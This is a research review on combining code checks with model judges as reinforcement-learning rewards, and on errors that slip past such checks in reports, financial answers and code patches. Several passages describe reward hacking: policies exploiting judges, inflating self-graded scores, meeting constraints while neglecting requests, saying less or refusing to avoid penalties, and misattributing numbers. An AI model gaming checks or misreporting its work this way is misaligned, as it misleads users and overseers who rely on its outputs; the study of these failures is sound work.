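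The check also prevented a collapse in accuracy. When the reward model alone was used for training on hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. The reward-model-only scores in the table presumably come from before such a collapse.

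Most of HERO's benefit seems to come from ranking wrong answers. A version that ranked only the rejected answers scored 61.4 on the easy tests and 68.4 on the hard one. A version that ranked only the accepted answers apparently scored 59.4 and 62.2, about a point above the check alone. This matters for the checkout report because, when every figure passes the check, only the ranking among accepted outputs can reward better interpretation. That ranking might help more with reports than with mathematics answers, though, because a report has more room for improvement after it passes.

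HERO reduced wrong final answers, the only errors anyone counted. Nobody measured whether the reasoning became clearer or more misleading. GPT-4o was told to compare each answer with the reference without solving the problem, and Tao and colleagues list the noise and prompt sensitivity of such judges among their study's limitations. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

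### Step-level scores when every answer fails

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, so it covers a part of the output that an answer key can't. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) adds one to GRPO but gives the answer check priority. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses only the check. If every answer is wrong, training uses the step scores instead, and each step is credited with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The policy therefore gets more credit for a step that is followed by high-scoring steps.

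Groups without a right answer are common. Before training, the smaller of the two models failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. After one pass through the data with ordinary GRPO, it still failed every attempt on 40%.

The table gives this 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

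| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Check only | 24.8 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, no check | 10.0 |
| The same reward, used only when every answer fails | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step-by-step reward, no check | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Giving the check priority accounts for much of the difference. The multiplied step scores performed very badly alone, but as a fallback to the check they came within about a point of the full method. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements over the check alone of about 20% for this model and 12% for a larger one. These percentages appear to be averages of relative gains, and the accuracy gains are 3.0 and 1.6 points. About two thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark of competition problems.

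The researchers also tested whether the reasoning itself improved by scoring it with Math-Shepherd, a second process reward model that they hadn't used to train these policies. Math-Shepherd gave VeriGate's solutions an average score of 0.14, compared with 0.03 for the policy trained on the multiplied step scores without the check. The model that had supplied the training scores ranked the two policies the other way, at 0.20 and 0.51, so the policy without the check had learned to get high scores from that particular model. The comparison omits the policy trained on the check alone, so it can't show whether adding step scores to the check made the reasoning better or worse.

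The step scores in VeriGate only reward solutions with wrong answers, which gives some reason for concern. The scores help the policy towards a right answer if they track real progress, but otherwise the policy may learn to write wrong solutions that look sound. VeriGate produced far fewer wrong answers with high step scores than the multiplied reward did, but apparently more than the check alone did, except at the highest scores.

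Developers of tool-using agents have given code checks quite different amounts of influence over the reward. In *Learning What to Change* (2026), an educational agent earns nothing if code detects that it has corrupted protected data. Otherwise, graded code checks count for 70% of the reward and a judge for 30%. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) mixes judge and rule-based rewards 9 to 1, and describes the rule-based share as an anchor against reward hacking.

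*Agent World Model* (2026) compares a judge alone, code alone, and a judge given the code's findings from the agent's database. The judge with the code's findings did best at every model size. Code alone didn't consistently beat the judge alone, and for the largest model the judge alone did better on all four reported scores.

### Checklists that only a judge scores

Soft-RLVR, the method from *Soft-SVeRL*, doesn't use code in its reward, so it isn't a true hybrid. It is still a useful comparison because Dash and colleagues used prompts whose constraints code can check, such as length limits and required keywords. This let them measure how much worse a judge is than the check it replaces.

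A language model turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight items, and a judge marked each item as met or not met. The reward was the fraction of items met. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model being trained improved from 73.9% to 84.2% with a smaller judge and 85.0% with a larger one. Training against the checking code itself reached 88.9%. Accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, which the reward didn't cover, rose slightly.

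A shorter set of runs tested how much of the shortfall came from faults in the generated checklists and how much from the way the judge applied them. With the larger judge and generated checklists, the policy reached 84.0%. Replacing the checklists with the true constraints raised this to 86.6%, and replacing the judge with code raised it to 87.2%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the checklists.

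Averaging a judge's verdicts on individual checklist items reduces noise, but it also reduces the penalty for missing one item. The smaller judge accepted 87% of the items that a response met and 28% of those it didn't. When asked for one verdict on the whole response, it accepted 48% of fully correct responses and 34% of faulty ones. Suppose a checklist has eight items and the judge's errors are independent. With averaging, a response that meets all eight items has an expected reward of 0.87, and one that misses a single item has 0.80. With one overall verdict, the expected rewards are 0.48 and 0.34. That gap is about twice as large, but the overall verdict is so noisy that it amounts to only about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for the checklist.

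Dash and colleagues give a formal condition under which the checklist is better. They compare each reward's training update with the update from an ideal all-or-nothing reward. For a faulty response, the checklist is at least as close to the ideal if

(1 − *q*′ + α′Δ)² + 1/(4*K*) ≤ 1 − *q*.

Here, *K* is the number of items and Δ is the share of them that the response meets. The judge correctly rejects a share *q*′ of unmet items when it scores items separately, and a share *q* of faulty responses when it gives an overall verdict. The quantity α′ is *q*′ plus the share of met items that the judge accepts, minus 1. The squared term is the bias from partial credit, and 1/(4*K*) is the most that noise can add after averaging. With the smaller judge's figures, the condition fails for any faulty response that meets more than about half of its items, no matter how long the list is.

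This guarantee doesn't cover a checkout report that omits only the caveat about twelve metrics. The policy may still learn more from the checklist, because GRPO compares responses with one another, so the gap between them matters relative to the noise. But the caveat is worth only about 0.07.

Training results were also mixed. With the smaller judge, the checklist beat the overall verdict on IFEval, 84.2% to 80.8%. With the larger judge, the overall verdict did slightly better, 85.6% to 85.0%.

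Dash and colleagues also let the policy judge its own responses. Since training updated the writer and the judge together, the policy could raise its reward by marking more items as met without writing better responses. IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. In another run, the judge was a frozen copy of the untrained policy, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 73.8%. This suggests that accuracy fell in the first run because the judge was trained along with the writer, and not merely because the judge was weak.

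To prevent the collapse, they kept training the model on items with known labels and on its own recent responses. They also penalized it for accepting items in responses that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The labeled items partly serve as a check, because they give the judge a standard that the policy can't change.

These experiments include a check-only run and a judge-only run, but none that combines them. They also can't show whether the content of the responses got worse. Dash and colleagues mention a response that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* as science fiction. Such a response can satisfy every coded constraint, but a judge may reject it because many people classify those books as political fiction.

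### Answers that meet the constraints but neglect the request

Two studies of the same kind of task did measure the content. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model using only a code check of whether its answers met the constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges general answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They recommended adding a reward model trained on preferences to balance meeting constraints with general answer quality.

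Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same pattern in five model configurations. Constraint satisfaction rose from an average of 27.0% to 44.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a finished commercial model, showed the same fault when it met a requirement to include exactly five numbers by writing little more than the digits 0 to 4. It answered the same request well without the requirement.

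Yoon and colleagues added a quality term called CALIF, which doesn't need a judge. Before training, they recorded two answers to each prompt, one written with the constraints and one without. They then calculated how likely the untrained model was to write each answer given only the request. These likelihoods set a floor and a ceiling. A response that satisfies at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its likelihood falls between them. It earns only the check's reward if its likelihood is below the floor, and nothing if it is above the ceiling. Without a ceiling, the policy learned to repeat predictable phrases.

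With CALIF, the average quality rating was 4.6, slightly above the starting level, but constraint satisfaction reached only 34.6%, so more than half of the gain in the checked part was lost. Yoon and colleagues also found that, on prompts where a policy had newly learned to pass the check, quality fell by 2.05 points with the check alone and by 0.28 with CALIF.

Some loss of quality may be unavoidable because the constraints can conflict with the request. Pyatkin and colleagues cite a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. The small loss under CALIF suggests that most of the damage was avoidable, though CALIF's newly passed prompts may have been the easier ones. The ratings also came from a model, and a low rating can mean that an answer was unhelpful or that it was false. Even so, the results are good evidence that training against a check can shift faults into the unscored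 part, and that adding a term for what the check omits can largely prevent this.

A judge or reward model can also supply the added term, but the tests of this are less informative. Peng and colleagues trained with their combined reward, with code alone and with the judge alone. Code alone did much worse. Reward grew fastest with the judge alone, and they suspect this was because the judge was easier to exploit. The reward in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) penalizes responses that pass the check but score below a stronger model's average on the same prompt. The paper reports the best results for this reward on ruIFEval, but that benchmark tests checkable instructions, so it gives little evidence of whether the content improved.

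### Avoiding false claims by saying less

The checkout report could avoid misinterpreting the results by leaving out any interpretation. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that their policies moved toward this kind of omission when the reward punished false claims.

They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, on a mixture of short and long answers. Code scored the short ones, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a malformed one. Guessing therefore had a higher expected score than refusing only when the model had more than a 10% chance of being right, whereas in Shi and colleagues' experiment it always did. For long answers, a model judge split the text into separate claims and compared each with a reference document. The answer scored 1 if every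 claim had support and 0 otherwise. Code and the judge never scored the same answer, so the experiment combined them only across tasks.

An answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. To discourage very short answers, Wang and colleagues had the same judge rate each answer's *information density* and penalized low ratings. An answer lost 0.2 if it had no extra detail, 0.1 if it had some, and nothing if it was rich in detail.

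A hypothetical example shows why this might not be enough. Suppose each claim is independently correct 90% of the time. A bare answer with two claims is entirely correct 81% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.61 after the 0.2 penalty. A rich answer with ten claims is entirely correct only 35% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.35. If each claim is 98% reliable, the rich answer has the higher expected reward, 0.82 compared with 0.76. The policy would therefore learn to give detail only where it is already very accurate.

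Even with the density penalty, both models made fewer claims after training. The table shows estimates of the average number of false or unsupported claims and of supported claims per answer, based on the published counts and accuracies. The models answer from a supplied document in the Facts Grounding test and from their own knowledge in the other two.

| Test and model | False or unsupported claims | Supported claims |
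|---|---|---|
| Facts Grounding, Qwen3-4B | 1.4 → 0.3 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Facts Grounding, MiMo-7B | 2.1 → 0.3 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| FactScore, Qwen3-4B | 11.8 → 1.9 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| FactScore, MiMo-7B | 15.9 → 8.2 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| LongFact, Qwen3-4B | 2.3 → 0.4 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| LongFact, MiMo-7B | 3.6 → 1.4 | 19.7 → 14.5 |

The number of false claims fell in every row, so total error fell by that measure. The number of supported claims also fell in five of the six rows. On LongFact, training removed about three supported claims from Qwen3-4B's responses for every false one. Some of those supported claims may have been padding, but a lost caveat would be counted the same way.

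The FactScore rows also count refusals as fully correct, because they contain no claims. After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of those questions. Its share of fully correct answers rose from 5% to 44%, and refusals could account for most of that increase. The Facts Grounding results are weaker for a different reason: the training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the other two tests using web searches.

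Wang and colleagues tried two other reward terms to make the answers more informative. The first rewarded an answer if a judge rated it more informative than the untrained model's answer. It did not noticeably raise the number of claims, perhaps because the judge marked down the untrained model's answers for their false claims. The second rewarded the number of claims directly, as a fraction of the number in the untrained model's answer. It made the answers longer but had the lowest accuracy of the three methods on all three tests.

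The density penalty and its alternatives make the reward account for brevity, which previously went unscored, and so give the policy a reason to include more. Wang and colleagues report no scores for a run without any such term, so it is uncertain how well the penalty worked. The claim-count reward clearly made outputs less brief, but it also led to more false claims. For the checkout report, a reward for the number of caveats could similarly produce more caveats, including irrelevant or mistaken ones.

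### Reports graded by human experts

The five main experiments give the following answers to the four questions.

| Study | Check alone | Judge alone | Measured beyond the reward | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Yes | Yes, a reward model | Nothing | Code and GPT-4o, for final answers |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Yes | Yes, a process reward model | Reasoning, but not for the check-only policy | A second process reward model |
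| Dash and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but no combined run | Mathematics | Code |
| Yoon and colleagues | Yes | No, the added term isn't a judge | How well responses answered the request | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Number of claims, which the reward covered indirectly | GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Human experts didn't grade the quality of the outputs in any of these experiments. To answer the question about partly checked reports, researchers would need to train a model on data analysis, science or research reports with both a check and a judge, then have experts grade the interpretation, caveats and framing. A limited search found no such experiment, although one may exist. Without it, the evidence doesn't show whether a hybrid reward reduces the errors in those parts of a report or moves them.

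DeepAnalyze, described earlier, trains with a suitable task and reward but doesn't fill this gap. *VeriGraph* (2026) also trains agents to analyze data. A judge scores the agent's claims from 0 to 3, against a reference answer in some tasks and against the evidence the agent gathered in others. An unsupported causal claim could lose marks in the second kind of task, but the judge is a model.

In science, *ReviewRL* (2025) trains a model to write peer reviews. The reward is a weighted sum of a rule-based score and a score from a judge that compares each review with a reference. The rules test only the format and the consistency of the numerical rating, so they can't confirm any of the review's claims about the paper.

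*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) involves human experts in designing the reward. It turns a small amount of their judgment into criteria and combines these with automatic measures of search quality. It reports gains of up to 6% to 7% in how often and how high the right documents appear in search results.

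## Reviews of finished reports and code that passed their checks

Researchers have reviewed research papers, financial answers and software produced by AI agents for errors that automatic checks miss. These reviews show where the remaining errors are. They can't show whether training with the checks moved errors into the unchecked parts or only removed errors from the checked parts, because the reviewers have no copy of the agent trained without the checks.

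### Data analyses that no check had filtered

A review of unfiltered outputs illustrates how large the composition effect can be. In *DAComp*, Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025) gave agents 100 open-ended business questions. The agents had to write code to analyze a database, then report their findings and recommendations. On average, 59% of failures were in execution and calculation, 21% in planning the analysis, and 20% in interpreting and combining the results.

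If a developer then added a program that caught every failure of execution and calculation, interpretation failures would go from a fifth of all failures to half of the remaining ones, even though there were no new misreadings.

Of the three types of failure in this collection, execution and calculation was still the largest, although it is the one that code can most easily check. Its share was no smaller for GPT-5, the agent with the highest overall score, at 64% of failures. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 59%. These results count against the idea that agents now calculate reliably and fail only at judgment.

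The split may also reflect the benchmark's scoring. Its rubrics give accuracy 66% of the weight and insightfulness only 20%, so a missing insight was less likely to count as a failure. Agents scored well when asked what had happened, but much lower on questions that called for more interpretation, such as why it had happened or what the company should do. All the agents tested date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer calculation errors.

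### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Many checks on a report's figures only confirm that a number appears somewhere in the underlying data. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such a check would miss. It used papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. The agents submitted their code, logs and result files with each paper, so a reviewer could trace a number to the experiment that produced it.

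The benchmark's own judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. It rarely recorded outright cheating. Papers failed 1% of the criteria on hard-coded results, but 52% of the criteria on whether the paper matched the code. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, while its logs showed 320. The pass rate depends on the judge, though. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6.

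They then labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, including many that their automatic checker had certified, so that they could measure its precision. Of the 256, 45 were settings or extraction errors and not results. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the result that the paper described and 53 did not. Of those 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and the annotators couldn't find the other 6. After a correction for the uneven sampling, numbers from the wrong source made up 81% of the unsupported ones, and roughly a quarter to a third of all the reported results appeared to lack support.

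The mistakes were of several types:

- One paper gave 0.045 as the error of the proposed method, but the figure was a standard deviation from a different run.
- Another credited the proposed method with a fidelity of 0.9992, which the baseline had achieved.
- Some papers presented the result of a single run as the average over several.
- One reported a computing overhead of 1.57 times, and the only match in the files was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

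The last example points to a weakness in the 81% figure. The files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match something by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of genuine claims to create values that were certainly wrong, 88% of these values still appeared somewhere in the files. An invented number could therefore easily be placed in the wrong-source category. Cases where an agent reported the right metric for the wrong method are much better evidence of a mix-up than a chance match with a timer. The six missing numbers don't prove invention either, since an agent may have calculated a value and never saved it.

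A program that only checked whether a reported number appeared in the source files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. If the 4.2% in the checkout report were really the result for mobile visitors alone, such a program would still accept it, because 4.2% appears in the shop's files.

Code can do better by also checking the context. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It certifies the number only if the match is close enough and better than the match for any of ten slightly altered values. Of the 85 numbers that it certified, 78 were correctly sourced. But it certified less than a quarter of all results, and 19 of the 31 held-out results that it did not certify were correctly sourced too. A pass from this checker is therefore more informative than a failure, which is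 the reverse of most partial verifiers. A developer who used it as a training reward would often punish correct numbers, perhaps because they appeared in a sentence with several others.

Two people from the research team did all the labeling. They agreed on 94% of the results they both labeled, but when the first annotator relabeled 20 earlier results, only 75% of the labels stayed the same. Every change was to the wrong-source label, so the original count of wrong-source results may be slightly too low.

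### An agent whose headline numbers were right

The checker certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looked at only a few prominent numbers. The judge applied about 2.4 criteria per paper on where numbers came from. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 14% of these, while the agents that never passed the integrity review failed 39% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 may have reported its headline results correctly and been less careful with the rest.

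A policy trained against a judge of headline numbers would be expected to produce this pattern. However, nobody has shown that Claude Opus 5.5 was trained that way, and its other numbers may be better than they look. The researchers read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were correctly sourced but surrounded by other figures, while others had been calculated by the agent as it wrote and not saved in any file. They treat the training explanation as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require labeling a larger sample of this agent's claims.

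### Correct values with the wrong meaning

Financial filings are a stricter test, because accounting rules fix what each number refers to. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked three agents 540 questions about documents filed with the US securities regulator. One question was how many shares the Point72 group of investment firms held in the game publisher Take-Two at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The group as a whole held 2,854,645 shares.

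Code gives each number three separate verdicts. A number passes on *value* if its digits and arithmetic match the cited source. It passes on *binding* if it belongs to the company, accounting concept, period, unit and scope that the agent attached to it. It passes on *support* if the cited source is authoritative and backs both the number and its meaning. The answer of 256 passes on value but fails on binding and support.

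| Agent | Value passes | Binding passes | Support passes | Right value, wrong meaning | Share of failing claims with right value, wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 6.2% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 5.3% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 14.9% | 68% |

The agents almost never miscopied a number. Most claims that failed at least one verdict had the right value but the wrong meaning. Questions about groups of firms made up 11% of the benchmark but produced 44% of these errors, often because the agent had reported one firm's holding as the group's. On those questions, about 91% of claims passed on value, but fewer than half passed on binding.

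The definitions account for part of the result. The value check ignores factors of a thousand, so an answer of $0.54 million for an amount of $542 counts as a correct value with the wrong unit. An agent that does correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs also passes the value check but fails on binding. Without these arithmetic cases, the shares in the last column fall to 72%, 62% and 54%, all still above half.

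An expert's review of 360 claims supports the overall pattern. After weighting to represent all the claims, 88.0% passed on binding by the expert's labels and 90.6% by the program's. The expert saw labels from two language models before deciding, which could have influenced the judgments. The program came this close to the expert's labels only after extensive repairs, which raised Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8% for the same answers.

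These errors would count as unchecked in training only if the check was a search for the value in the source. An answer key would have caught 85 of Claude Opus 5.5's 90 errors and 69 of GPT-6 Astra's 71, because those values also differed from the reference answer. The other seven matched the reference value but had the wrong meaning, usually because the agent gave the wrong period. A report on new data has no answer key, so the developer of a checkout-report agent would have to check binding directly. Code could confirm that the 4.2% covers all visitors, the right dates and purchases rather than revenue, but this would not establish that the new page caused the difference.

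The comparison between agents also depends on how many of the requested values each one gave. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra declined to give about 17% to 18% of them, compared with 3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and an agent that declines hard questions has fewer chances to be wrong. All three agents also had to use a fixed search procedure that sometimes failed to retrieve the documents they needed, so some of their errors may come from missing evidence.

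### Qualifications lost before the report is written

A missing caveat can also originate in the tools an agent uses. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied an AI research assistant for the archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The assistant searches 17,807 documents through tools that return their results as text. When a user asked for documents from 1920, one tool fetched the first 20 of 4,772 matches and returned "Found 20 document(s)", with no indication that the list was incomplete.

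Jeffries built 40 cases from four such faults and wrote two versions of the tool's text for each case. One version left out the limits of the result and the other stated them. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered from each version five times. The table covers the 32 cases that Jeffries hadn't used to adjust the grading, and gives the share of answers with a claim that was false or that the evidence couldn't support.

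| What the tool's text left out | Limits omitted | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the document was not searched | 100% | 8% |
| More results existed than the tool listed | 62% | 0% |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier used | 100% | 94% |

For the first three faults, most of the unsupported claims disappeared once the agent had the relevant information. In the 20% for page numbers, by contrast, the agents dropped a qualification they had received. The tool marked its page number as an estimate, then gave a second page number based on the same guess. Agents sometimes presented the second number as definite. The equivalent in the checkout report would be keeping the caveat on the 4.2% but dropping it from a revenue forecast based on that figure.

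Clear wording did little to stop agents from confusing identifiers. Even when a document's number was correctly labeled, agents still gave it to users who had asked for a scan's number. Jeffries concludes that code should enforce this distinction, for example by rejecting a number of the wrong type.

Judges that see only the tool's text can miss the same errors. Jeffries wrote false answers for the first three faults and asked three models whether the tool's text supported them. The models accepted all 90 answers when the text omitted the limits and rejected all 90 when it stated them. A hybrid reward that uses such a judge could therefore give a full score to a report that wrongly described 20 documents as the complete list, and training would reinforce that error.

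The percentages don't estimate how often this happens in practice, because Jeffries chose cases from faults already found in one system, and each agent answered once without being able to search again. The improved text also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term is absent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the instructions. Coding agents given a short audit prompt found similar omissions outside the archive, in two open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes.

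### Patches that passed their tests

As a long-established second check on code, a maintainer usually reads a proposed change, called a patch or pull request, before a project accepts it. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, compared maintainers' decisions with the results of automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that scores a patch by whether it passes the project's tests.

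Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether to accept each one or request changes. They weren't told which patches came from an AI. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, wrote the patches. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 appear to be the ones METR used to check whether the tests reject good work.

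Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions.

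The gap was about 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest, so its size depends heavily on the project or its reviewers. Fussiness about details doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the results were similar when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection:

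- *Core functionality*: the patch didn't solve the problem or contained bugs.
- *Breaking other code*: the patch solved the problem but damaged something else in the project.
- *Code quality*: the patch was verbose, for example, or didn't follow the project's conventions.

Of these, only code quality is clearly outside what the tests cover. The tests were meant to check whether a patch solves the problem, so a patch that doesn't is an error they wrongly passed, like the wrong programs in Zhang's training experiment. A developer could catch some of these errors with better tests, but would need a different check or a reader to assess code quality.

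METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without their usual automatic tools, and they could have recognized some of the human patches. METR also asked them to ignore whether a patch included its own tests, which favored the agents.

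The agents are also old as of October 2026. The most recent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, and later models may have a smaller gap. METR found weak evidence that the gap had been growing, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that were the best available at release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no growth.

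### Tests that reject correct work

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If the tests had rejected good patches, this assumption would have made the gap look too large. To check it, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for this rate barely changed the results. But with so few issues, the true rate could still be almost 20%, and METR hadn't chosen the patches at random.

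OpenAI's July 2026 benchmark audit showed that some tests reject correct work. A reviewer who relied on such tests could underestimate how often errors move to the unchecked parts, for the same reason that applied to the strict answer checker in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

### What happens after code is merged

Sometimes neither a project's tests nor its maintainers check a claim about its code. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 patches that AI agents wrote to make software faster. Ordinary tests check whether a program's output is right, not whether it runs faster, and only 11% of the patches included a performance test or benchmark.

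Qi and colleagues reran 30 patches that maintainers had merged. Of these, 18 delivered the speed improvement the agent had claimed, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs the tests didn't cover. The speed claims resemble the interpretation in a data report, because they appear in prose next to code that passes its checks. However, the sample is small and includes only merged patches that changed a test, so the proportions may not apply to agents' patches in general.

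*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a much larger study, found less cause for concern. It measured how often projects undid merged patches within 90 days. Projects undid 11.5% of the human patches, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Agents' patches were less likely than human ones to contain a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written into the code (2.9% compared with 4.6%).

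If agents' code regularly passed review with more hidden faults than human code, projects might revert it more often. Only Devin's code was reverted more often than human code. But programmers may give agents easier and better-defined tasks, which would lower their revert rates. Kraishan identified reverts from commit messages, so the study also misses faults that someone fixed without mentioning a revert and faults that nobody noticed. The patches date from December 2024 to July 2025.

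### Relocation or composition

Two of the findings are consistent with errors moving to the unchecked parts. Claude Opus 5.5's headline numbers were apparently more reliable than its other numbers, which is what we would expect if training had rewarded only the numbers that a judge looks at. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers flagged more of its passing patches for not solving the problem. However, 51 of the newer model's patches passed, compared with 30 of the older model's, so more patches could have had this fault. Both findings could have occurred even if training caused no additional errors.

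Composition alone could explain the next step in the same series. The number of acceptable patches barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but on many issues where the older model had failed the tests, the newer model's patches failed only on code quality. A reviewer who read only the patches that passed the tests would have found more quality problems in the newer model's work and might have concluded that its code quality had worsened, even though its patches for those issues were better than the older model's.

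The NumTrace results also look like composition. Of Claude Opus 5.5's failures, 82% had the right value but the wrong meaning. This was the largest share of any agent, but Claude Opus 5.5 made such errors less than half as often as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its share is high because it made few errors of other kinds. Of the three agents, the two that copied numbers more accurately also attached the right meaning to them more often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if there were a strong trade-off between the two skills. However, the agents differ in too many other ways for this to rule out relocation within any one of them.

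Either explanation could account for the misattributed numbers in the research papers, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues had no earlier version of the agents for comparison. Neither explanation fits most of the unsupported claims in Jeffries's experiment, because those claims appeared or disappeared when the wording of the tool's output changed and the models stayed the same. A developer could therefore prevent many of them without retraining the models.

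## Whether judges and human readers catch the errors that remain

The break-even rule depends on how often readers catch checked errors (*c*) and unchecked ones (*u*), but the values used so far for both rates were invented. Several studies have measured how well people or model judges recognize errors. In most, researchers planted the errors, and only one study compared human detection before and after training.

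### Readers who can see the calculation

Suppose a chatbot tells a product manager that 31.30% of users leave between adding an item to the cart and starting checkout. The manager can't tell which users the figure covers without reading the chatbot's code. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that attaches a *citation* to each such number. Hovering over the number shows that the system selected mobile sessions from South Africa, found that 67.3% added an item to the cart and 36% reached checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

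An experiment tested whether this helps people judge claims. Ninety people whose work involves data analysis each rated ten statements about an online shop's data from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). Thirty saw only the statements, thirty also saw the code and its output, and thirty saw citations.

Four of the ten statements were false. Two misreported a correct result. For example, the United States had 1,844 times as many sessions as Colombia, but the statement gave the figure as over 2,000. The other two came from calculations with a missing filter. One gave email's share of traffic from people aged 45 to 70 as 45%, but the calculation covered all ages.

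| What readers saw | Average rating of true statements | Average rating of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citations | 2.79 | −2.17 |

On average, evidence for the numbers made false claims less believable. But the citations had a large advantage because they marked every error in red. A real fact-checking system would miss some errors, and its unmarked citations might make the missed errors more convincing. In an experiment with 90 other people and only true statements, citations without red marks raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55. Law and colleagues didn't test whether unmarked citations do the same for false statements.

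The code condition is a better guide to unmarked evidence. Its average of 0.03 covers all four false statements, and the published results don't separate the two types of error, so readers may have been unsure about all four or may have caught one type and believed the other. A missing filter is probably harder to spot in code, since the reader has to notice something that isn't there. More than half of this group had little or no coding experience, and one reader considered the statements accurate because they mostly matched the code's output. The manager in the checkout example could make the same mistake, because the code would confirm the 4.2% but wouldn't show how visitors came to see each page.

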